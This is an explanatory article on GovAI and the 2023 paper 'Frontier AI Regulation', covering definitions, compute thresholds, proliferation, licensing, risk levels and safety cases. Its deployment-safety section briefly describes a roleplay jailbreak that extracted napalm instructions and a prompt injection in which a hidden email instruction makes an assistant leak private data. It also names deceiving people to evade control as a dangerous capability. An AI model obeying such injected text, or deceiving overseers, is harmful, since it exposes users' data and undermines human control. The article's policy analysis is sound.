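# GovAI's focus on frontier AI models and the 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation"

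## What GovAI is and why it turned to the most capable models

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research organisation based in London. Its researchers study how governments and companies can handle the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and it runs fellowships that prepare people to work on the subject. From about 2022, GovAI focused more of its research on the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known result is the July 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, which argued for regulating such models as a separate class.

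A foundation model is a model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier AI model" to mean a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip doing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in later rules. Ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

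An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers it acquires in training) anyone can download and run. "Frontier AI Regulation" calls such models "open-source", even if they come with a licence restricting their use. "Licensing" here means requiring government permission to develop or deploy a model, which is unrelated to those licences.

### From a Yale research group to a London nonprofit

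GovAI's earliest predecessor, the Global Politics of AI Research Group, started at Yale University in 2016. A second group followed at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded GovAI in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to GovAI's website.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as a university centre depended on his appointment, according to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* (2021). The plan was for Dafoe to stay on as co-leader, and a reader asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, replied that people would step back from decisions in which they had a clear conflict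 of interest, and that no single sector should hold a majority on the board. When GovAI relaunched that October, Ben Garfinkel was acting director. Dafoe was president, an advisory role, while running a strategy and governance team at DeepMind.

Most of GovAI's money has come from philanthropy. As of its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* records nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022 and a little over $600,000 from the next donor on its list. GovAI's published policy around that time was to take no money from private companies. It spent $3.9 million in 2023. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $11.9 million in 2025 and had 40 full-time staff at the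 end of that year. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still funds GovAI.

### A wide field before 2022

The first research agenda, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), was very broad and divided the subject into three clusters. The "technical landscape" covered what AI systems could do, when, and with which inputs of computing power, data and talent. "AI politics" covered conflicts between groups with different interests, including issues such as unemployment, inequality, surveillance and races between states. "Ideal governance" covered the institutions and values that people would choose if they could agree.

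Wide as it was, the agenda put its weight on extreme risks more than on moderate or small ones. Dafoe explained this by his readership: he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism. He also gave more room to risks than to opportunities, partly because risks are often more urgent to anticipate and markets are often less likely to deal with them. He named four sources of catastrophe:

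- totalitarian rule that AI makes hard to overthrow
- war between great powers
- superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values
- competition so fierce that everyone sacrifices what they care about to keep up

Only the mismatch of goals is mainly about the model itself. The rest depend on what states and firms do with the technology, which helps explain why so much of the early research was political science.

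The 2023 concern nevertheless appears in the introduction. Dafoe asked readers to imagine a leading AI lab that comes to believe a big push could give it superhuman capabilities in areas such as hacking or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. In this scenario, nobody knows which capabilities will arrive first or how to build the system safely. Apart from the word "superhuman", this is close to the problem that GovAI researchers put to the US government five years later.

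But it was one problem among many. For 2021, GovAI listed 24 publications that its team wrote or helped with. Seven, the largest group, were in political science and international relations. Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe worked out which goods, "from oil to AI", deserve attention from the highest levels of a state. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz looked at how developing economies might cope with AI. Other publications included a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers and a history of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of the 1940s for international control of nuclear technology. Garfinkel singled out for praise a paper on cooperative AI, the study of how machines and people can solve problems of cooperation. The paper had led to a $15 million foundation. None of the 24 titles mentions language models or foundation models, though a separate list of work by GovAI's wider network includes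 a paper on large language models.

### How the focus narrowed

The change was gradual. In the same 2021 exchange about conflicts of interest, Anderljung wrote that most of GovAI's work had been "fairly foundational", but that it had produced more research with concrete advice for policymakers in the previous year or two. He attributed this to a maturing field, governments starting to want AI regulation, and the interests of some of the staff. At the relaunch, GovAI expected its core research to stay largely the same, perhaps with more policy advice.

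The clearest sign of GovAI's turn to the most capable models is *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* (Anderljung, 2022), published on 1 August 2022. It introduced a team made up of Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Lennart Heim, who would concentrate on three "bets". One was compute governance, the use of computing power as a policy tool, for instance to monitor what models can do or to identify high-risk systems for scrutiny. Another was how "frontier labs" should govern themselves. The last was which present-day regulation would help most with the risks of advanced AI, and GovAI explicitly asked whether foundation models should be a target of regulation.

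OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later, on 30 November 2022, so it cannot be the reason GovAI took up this work, though it may well be why so many people later wanted to hear about it. By the end of 2022, a team at GovAI was working on ways to influence the companies that build large models, whereas the 2021 list had been mostly about states, economies and public institutions. The questions were still open, but within a year the team's three members and a fourth author had answered them in a submission to the US government.

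In GovAI's 2023 annual report, Garfinkel described a more consistent history, writing that the organisation had made a bet on AI, "especially general-purpose AI", nearly a decade earlier. The 2018 agenda partly supports this, since it covered advanced AI in general and treated sudden, broad progress as a serious possibility. The 2021 publications support it much less. The report also asked for donations, which gave him a reason to present a neater history. GovAI's focus seems to have narrowed gradually, rather than staying fixed for a decade or changing suddenly in 2022.

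GovAI also continued to work on other subjects. In the period covered by the same report, it hired its first staff researcher on the effects of automation on jobs. On its website, GovAI calls threats to security from general-purpose AI its "central focus" and says it also supports research on unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable decisions by companies.

### Governments start to pay attention

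But the audience did change abruptly. In December 2022 Stanford HAI's *Biggest AI Headlines in 2022* (2022) named generative AI, which produces text or images, the story of the year, citing ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, in March 2023. In May the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the national priorities for AI should be. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that future systems might threaten human survival. By the end of the year 28 countries had met at a summit on AI safety in Britain, and the United States had issued a long executive order on AI.

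The British government also adopted the phrase "frontier AI" for its summit, but defined it by ability alone. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* applied it to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. This definition leaves out danger, which is essential to the one in the July 2023 paper.

This was a good moment for a small research group that already had a policy team to have a proposal ready. Garfinkel said that 2023 was in many ways the moment GovAI had spent years preparing for.

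### The reasons GovAI researchers gave

*National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the OSTP dated 7 July 2023, is the fullest short statement of why frontier models deserve special attention. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) wrote it under their own names and noted that the views were not GovAI's, so it is evidence of what the people leading this work thought rather than of an institutional position.

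They began with harm that foundation models were already causing. Language models could produce racist and sexist text or help with disinformation and cyberattacks, and image generators could make pornographic fakes of real people without their consent. They then turned to the economy's dependence on a few frontier models. Many applications are built on these models, so a flaw in one can spread quickly through the economy, which is especially worrying if the applications run critical infrastructure.

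Their last argument was about scaling. Training a model with more compute, data and parameters predictably makes it more capable, but it is much harder to predict which abilities it will gain, and some may be ones its developers never aimed for. Schuett and colleagues said these might include manipulating people, finding security holes in software and developing new biological weapons. They thought the next generation of models, trained with substantially more compute than any before, had a high enough chance of dangerous capabilities to warrant regulation.

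Some of these reasons also apply to less advanced models. A model well behind the state of the art can produce racist text or a fake photograph. The danger of a shared flaw depends on how many businesses build on a model, which reflects its popularity as much as its capability. Only the scaling argument applies specifically to the newest and largest models, so the case for focusing on them rests mostly on the claims that more compute will keep producing more capability and that nobody can predict which capabilities those will be.

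"Frontier AI Regulation" hedges its first claim, acknowledging in a footnote that others thought the pace of scaling might be unsustainable. The claim has held up better than the footnote suggested it might. At the start of 2026, in GovAI's report for 2025, Garfinkel pointed to increasingly notable uses of AI in both cyberattack and cyberdefence. The same report describes a forecasting study, written partly by GovAI researchers, which found that language models had already passed capability thresholds relevant to epidemic risk that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. This is decent evidence that progress has been fast and poorly foreseen, but weaker evidence that training compute was the cause.

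Compute also had a practical appeal, because if it drives capability, governments have something they can count. Schuett and colleagues wrote that governments could use it to find out who is developing what, influence who gets access to which capabilities, and respond when someone breaks the rules. They wanted developers to report training runs above a certain size, and cloud companies to check the identity of very large customers, much as banks do. Their principle was "more compute, more responsibility", meaning that scrutiny should grow with the resources involved.

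"Frontier AI Regulation" is less certain about licensing. It says that deploying a frontier model, and possibly even developing one, might require a licence in future, but that it is unclear whether the next generation of models would justify this. It also concedes that its definition of a frontier model is too loose for binding law.

### Who wrote the July 2023 paper

The submission relied repeatedly on a longer paper that was about to appear, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had 24 authors. Four of them listed GovAI as an affiliation: Anderljung, Korinek, Schuett and Robert Trager. Eight others listed a company that builds AI models or its research arm. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI (Hadfield after three Toronto institutions); Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho listed Google DeepMind; Eric Horvitz listed Microsoft; and Sara Hooker listed Cohere For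 AI. Yonadav Shavit listed Harvard but did the work as a contractor for OpenAI, according to a footnote. The other eleven came from universities, think tanks, other nonprofits and a law firm.

The companies' part in the drafting was probably larger than nine in 24 suggests. The title page credits three people with a significant contribution that included writing and research. Two of them, Leung and O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI, and the third was Anderljung. But some of the company staff also had ties to GovAI. Barnhart, Brundage, Leung and O'Keefe had all been on the list of team members and affiliates that GovAI published in October 2021.

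Contributing to the paper could mean writing, giving detailed feedback or joining a workshop on a draft. Anderljung and colleagues stated that authorship did not imply that a person or their employer endorsed every claim, so the author list does not show, for instance, which of the 24 favoured licensing.

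## How the 2023 paper argues for regulating frontier models

### Which models count

Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of what would make a model dangerous enough to count as frontier AI. It might produce highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, enable catastrophic cyberattacks, evade human control by deceiving people, or let a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons. They saw no sign that any model in use in mid-2023 posed risks this severe.

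"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models as ones that "could" have dangerous capabilities. The word "could" matters because, if the law covered only models with proven dangerous capabilities, a developer would have to run the safety tests to find out whether the law required them. The law would also not affect how the developer trained the model. The paper argues that regulators should presume that the next generation of state-of-the-art models could be dangerous, and should exempt in advance any model with no reasonable chance of being so.

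The definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. In one experiment, researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anyone who builds such a system for that purpose intends the harm or can foresee it, so "Frontier AI Regulation" considers more targeted laws a better fit. This reasoning is weaker for a biology model that well-meaning scientists build to design vaccines, since they may not foresee its dangers.

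Some of the 24 authors preferred a definition based on the state of the art. It would cover work aimed at new and broad capabilities, for instance any model trained with more compute than those already in use. Nobody would have to judge how dangerous a model is to know whether the rules apply. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who was one of the 24, reached a similar view after running workshops on the question in the summer of 2023. They pointed out that a definition based on risk would eventually include models far behind the cutting edge, which is not what "frontier" normally means. The UK government's definition is also based on the state of the art.

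At first the two approaches cover nearly the same models, because Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with those that advance the state of the art. They later diverge if, for example, a model can help an amateur make a pathogen and ten better models come out over the next two years. A state-of-the-art definition would then exclude the old model, though it is as dangerous as ever, but the 2023 definition would cover it until society has better defences. The 2023 definition more closely fits the reason for regulating, but it relies on tests of danger that barely existed when the paper came out.

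### Unexpected capabilities

"Frontier AI Regulation" bases its case for regulation on three problems, the first of which is that new models' abilities are unpredictable. As a language model is scaled up, its average error at predicting text falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear much more abruptly. The paper's examples include arithmetic with remainders, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

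People also keep finding new abilities in a model after its release, by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised data), connecting it to tools or writing better prompts. In a January 2024 follow-up article, Anderljung and Korinek gave the example of asking a model to reason step by step. Researchers had wide access to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for nine months before anyone discovered how well this works.

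Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the sudden emergence of abilities is mostly a "mirage" created by the way researchers score answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per digit, it succeeds about 35% of the time. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden improvement in arithmetic when researchers count only fully correct answers.

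Anderljung and colleagues replied to critics in an appendix that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a car crashes. A smoother measure might have predicted a sudden leap in ability, but nobody knows beforehand which one to choose. This is a good reply for the purposes of regulation, because it hardly helps a regulator to learn afterwards that hacking skill grew steadily if nobody was tracking the right component of it. The critics do give a reason to hope that the problem will shrink as forecasting improves, and the paper calls for more research on prediction.

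Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, allows a more realistic test than arithmetic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives its cybersecurity skills as the main reason for withholding it from general release. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines public results from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits software flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

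It was less clear that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had probably risen sharply too. In curl, which is heavily audited, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

This supports a moderate version of the first problem. A seven-month jump could disrupt a regulator's timetable, but hacking skills were already improving quickly, and Anthropic noticed the jump before release. The evidence on where the skill came from supports the 2023 argument more strongly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model's strength in cybersecurity is a direct result of its general ability to understand and modify complex software. Developers who train a model to program better may therefore also make it better at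 hacking.

### Deployment safety

Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. Users "jailbreak" models with prompts that get round their restrictions. In a "prompt injection", an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient could cause an AI assistant to send the attacker private data. Whether a capability is harmful also depends on how it is used, since an honest company and a propagandist can both use a model's skill at writing copy. The first problem makes this one worse, because a developer cannot design a safeguard against a capability it does not know about.

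Anderljung and Korinek described a user who, in April 2023, got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a late grandmother telling a bedtime story. Safeguards have since become more elaborate, but developers still do not fully trust them. In June 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic warned that these precautions were not perfect.

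### Proliferation

In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished one was vastly cheaper. Far more people could therefore misuse such a model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues listed five examples of how quickly capabilities had spread:

| Original system | How it spread | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (realistic faces) | NVIDIA released it openly, and fake social media accounts used its pictures later that year | Immediate |
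| AlphaFold 2 (protein structures) | Other researchers built and released OpenFold, a similarly capable model | About 2 years |
| GPT-3 (language) | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on many benchmarks | About 7 months |
| LLaMA (language) | Users posted the model's parameters online, against Meta's terms | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT (language) | Stanford researchers tried to recreate it with Alpaca, for less than $600 | About 3 months |

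The authors warned that the cases in the table were not necessarily typical, and the cases also differ greatly from one another. Only OpenFold and Gopher involved somebody else building an equally good system, and Gopher came from one of the world's leading laboratories, which is not the kind of actor the authors were worried about. The authors concede in a footnote that Alpaca did not really match ChatGPT. The table is good evidence that capabilities spread, but weak evidence about how soon criminals or hostile governments get the best ones.

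Alpaca's method, distillation, has turned out to be important, though. Developers collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model on them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples and used these to further train an Alibaba model. Chinese military researchers have used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models in similar ways, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

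It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which rivalled Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, the German broadcaster DW reported. Fable 5 had come out only weeks earlier. The Trump administration claimed that Kimi K3 was distilled from Fable, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China is narrowing the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced chips.

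Whatever the cause, a gap of weeks on some benchmarks is much shorter than the one to two years that "Frontier AI Regulation" gave as common for reproducing a new result, so the proliferation problem looks worse than it did in 2023.

"Frontier AI Regulation" deals mostly with open release and theft. Distillation requires neither, because it works through the same interface that ordinary customers use. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories targeted its models' reasoning, coding and tool use, as Fox News reported in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The president's science adviser described campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts in a White House memo, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted in 2026. Guarding a model's parameters does little to prevent distillation, and checking customers' identities would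 do more if the checks can catch fake accounts.

### Why rules on use are not enough

Many existing and proposed AI rules applied to particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were valuable but would miss some of the worst risks. If nobody knows what a model can do, regulators cannot work out in advance which users to watch, and a terrorist group is much harder to regulate than a power company. If safeguards can fail, releasing the model is itself a risk. Once copies have spread, nobody can recall them. They concluded that regulation has to cover development, release and the period afterwards. Development needs its own rules because thieves can steal a model before release, and because companies often use new models internally first.

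Anderljung and Korinek accepted that rules on use can deal with many harms. They compared their approach to aviation, where a regulator approves each new aeroplane before it flies and there are also rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers.

This argument assumes that building a frontier model stays expensive. "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that if millions of people could do it, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks. Distillation has not enabled millions of people to build frontier models, but it weakens a strategy of supervising a few American companies, since some of the firms catching up are beyond the reach of American regulators.

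### The argument for waiting

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, thought this kind of regulation was premature. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written during the 2024 debate over a Californian bill on frontier models, he argued for waiting until the potential for catastrophe was clearer. To think that this would be too late, he wrote, a person must believe all of the following:

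- models will leap from almost harmless to catastrophic
- the dangerous models will be uncontrolled, because a developer releases them openly or guards them badly, or because a malicious actor builds its own
- policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months

Ball thought the leap was the most believable of these and flatly rejected the idea that governments would do nothing. Events in 2026 partly support him. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and in June the White House issued an executive order with guidance for companies that build frontier models. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* welcomed the order for promoting development while considering security.

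But governments that care about the risk can still act too slowly. If rivals can come close to a leading model within weeks, there is little time to draft a careful law after danger is first clearly demonstrated. LawAI, a legal research institute, also doubted that waiting would produce better legislation, and argued that if early safety bills fail, the likely result is worse law or none. Ball's objection was mainly about timing, and a year later Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed frontier AI statutes that would cover large developers.

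### From voluntary standards to licences

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. The first is a process for writing safety standards, involving AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives. Governments would help by funding research into testing, because good tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist.

The second is visibility, meaning that regulators know what developers are doing. Companies could disclose information voluntarily or under a legal duty, auditors could inspect them, and the law could protect whistleblowers. Toner and Fist thought governments could start on this part at once. They thought it was too early to require licences or particular safety tests, because the tests were immature and regulators had little expertise.

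The third is compliance, for which "Frontier AI Regulation" described increasingly strict measures. The least strict is for companies to certify themselves against voluntary standards, which the paper said would probably not be enough. A stricter option is a supervisory authority that can publicly name companies that break the rules, fine them or shut them out of the market. The strictest is licensing, which requires a company to show that it meets the standards before it acts, instead of punishing it after it has broken the rules.

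"Frontier AI Regulation" makes licensing conditional on evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and signs that other approaches are inadequate. It says that licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden. A licence to deploy would resemble the approval of a new medicine. Licences to develop are less common, but the United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens. A licence to develop AI might require a developer to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before starting a training run.

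"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that licensing can also entrench the companies that hold the licences, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may end up serving it.

### Safety standards and levels of risk

Whatever the means of enforcement, the authors wanted developers to meet at least four standards:

- assess each model's dangerous capabilities, and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend
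- let independent experts examine it
- decide whether and how to release it according to the assessed risk
- keep watching after release, for instance by repeating a lighter assessment every three months

A capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

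For decisions about release, Anderljung and colleagues sketched four levels of risk:

| Assessed risk | What the developer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Release without extra restrictions | A chatbot that answers school biology questions |
| None found, but notable uncertainty | Monitor closely, perhaps for a year, and keep the parameters from high-risk parties | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
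| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Check customers' identities, limit uses and fine-tuning, monitor strictly | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict vaccine-resistant pathogens |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | Do not release; protect from theft and consider deleting | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

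Anthropic did not use these levels for Claude Mythos Preview, so placing the model on them requires interpretation. Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which rules out the two lowest levels, at least for cybersecurity. For new biological and chemical weapons, the company judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk would stay low even with a general release. That seems closer to the second level. A model can evidently be at different levels for different dangers, and the developer has to base its release decision on the highest one.

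The third level fits best overall. The skills that help an attacker break into software also help its maintainers repair it, so the model had a valuable and fairly safe use. Anthropic gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. If the company had released the model to everyone without adequate safeguards, it would have been treating a third-level model as a first-level one.

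Anthropic also met much of the second standard by giving the model to outside testers, including government bodies. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

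The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested additional practices for frontier models, including avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next. Anthropic did not follow this advice with Mythos Preview, which it described as a larger jump than most of its predecessors.

The restriction was also Anthropic's own choice. The company said it did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks. Another developer might have chosen differently. Anderljung and Korinek thought self-regulation was very unlikely to provide enough protection, especially as models become more capable and more companies compete.

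### Are the tools too weak?

Some people worried about human extinction thought the proposals did not go nearly far enough. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety, was glad the paper existed but called it unambitious and half-hearted about licensing. He objected particularly to a passage on shutting companies out of the market for egregious breaches. Its example is a firm that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars in damage and ignores explicit instructions from a regulator. Stein-Perlman thought even one serious breach might kill everyone, so governments would have to oversee training runs to prevent it.

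Justin Bullock, one of the co-authors, replied that no rules achieve perfect compliance and that the aim was to find next steps a varied group could agree on. He added that the discussion of licensing allows for oversight of development, but conceded that it puts little emphasis on this. Stein-Perlman answered that the authors valued such oversight for keeping regulators informed but neglected its use in enforcing the rules. That is a little harsh, since the proposed development licence has conditions on security and risk assessment, but "Frontier AI Regulation" does not explain how a regulator would stop a training run that broke them.

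Anderljung largely agreed that stronger measures were necessary. He favoured something like licences for deployment, and ideally also for decisions to train especially risky models, with cloud companies checking that their largest customers have a licence. He was unsure about the timing, because the safety requirements were still so undeveloped. He thought the paper's main value was that a broad coalition had made the case for regulation, and he accepted weaker recommendations in return. He also thought that loud calls for strict rules from AI companies could backfire, because people would suspect their motives.

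Anderljung was bolder in January 2024, when he wrote with only one co-author, Korinek. They called for government intervention, probably under a new federal regulator, and suggested that the riskiest models might need a safety case, a structured argument from the developer, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The developer would have to convince the regulator that its model was acceptable, so the regulator would not have to prove that it was dangerous.

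## What researchers and lawmakers did with the idea, and which risks it can miss

Anderljung and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by listing what they did not know: how a law should define a frontier model, how well anyone could foresee its risks, and whether training would stay expensive enough for a handful of companies to be the right target. GovAI researchers worked on many of these questions over the next two years, while governments began writing rules before the questions were answered.

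### Which models, and how much risk

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example and estimated that a training run of that size would cost roughly $100 million in compute. A developer can work out how much compute a model will use before training starts, but can test for dangerous capabilities only once there is a model to test.

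In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) asked what a compute threshold is useful for. Compute is loosely connected to risk through three links: compute to better text prediction, prediction to capability, and capability to risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

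Heim and Koessler therefore wanted compute thresholds to serve only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. They added that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A model of any size can infringe copyright, for instance.

This leaves open which test results should count as too dangerous. Companies mostly answer with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for extra safeguards. A risk threshold is more direct, because it limits the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation guidance, for example, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommended that companies use risk thresholds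 to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions.

A December 2025 report by Luca Righetti, which GovAI summarised in its annual report, shows how rough these estimates are. Righetti imagined AI systems that let an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reached similar central estimates, all with high uncertainty.

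That is good enough to tell a serious danger from a trivial one, but not to check whether a model meets a strict limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The increase in Righetti's scenario is about 85,000 times as large as that limit. To show that a model meets such a limit, a developer would need far more precise evidence than anyone has.

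### How a developer could show that a model is safe enough

Buhl and colleagues, all at GovAI, examined what a safety case for a frontier model would look like. A safety case needs an objective, such as keeping risk below some limit; an argument that the model meets it; evidence for the argument; and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. Their sketch used an "inability argument", in which experts name the capabilities that would make a catastrophe possible and tests show that the model falls short of them. The margin has to allow for a year of improvements in prompting and tools. Once improvements exceed it, the developer must write a new safety case.

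An inability argument works only while models are too weak to do the damage. GovAI researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute outlined one for cyberattacks in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). By April 2026, Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to establish this reliably.

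The idea caught on anyway. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the International AI Safety Report drew on GovAI's definition. The paper also criticises work in this area for paying too little attention to a system's whole life. This seems only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who did plan for updates in their sketch. They raised a bigger worry themselves, which is that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that have used them for decades.

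Regulators must also decide how much detail to put in the law. A principle might require that systems be "safe and secure", while a rule might prescribe a particular testing protocol. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, advised governments to start mostly with principles, supervise companies closely, and move towards rules as safety practices mature. A detailed rule written today could soon be obsolete or encourage box-ticking. But they assumed that regulators have limited expertise, and broad principles without competent supervision would be little more than self-regulation. The plan therefore depends on building up regulators' capacity urgently, as they recommended.

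Anderljung and colleagues had also spotted a loophole in compute thresholds. A developer could openly release a model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold, and someone else could train it further until it exceeded that amount. They suggested minimum requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examined the wider problem of people and companies that modify somebody else's model. These "downstream developers" range from individuals to large corporations, and there are too many for one set of rules to suit them all. Williams and colleagues concluded that the law should first require the original developer to limit dangerous modifications, for example by restricting how customers can fine-tune the model. Downstream developers might need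 legal duties of their own if they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, as they often could with open-weight models, because the original developer cannot control how those are modified.

### From an appendix to the statute book

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to report how they protected the models' parameters and share safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

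The July 2023 version of "Frontier AI Regulation" already included the figure 10^26 FLOP, so officials could have taken the number from it. But they could easily have reached it independently, because the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and 10^26 is the next power of ten.

GovAI notes that expert witnesses cited the paper in testimony to both houses of Congress. One of them, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, testified to a Senate committee the month the paper came out. These citations show that the argument reached legislators quickly, but not that it changed what they did.

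GovAI's involvement is easier to trace in the European Union, where Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the AI Act's code of practice. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The code explains how companies can meet these duties.

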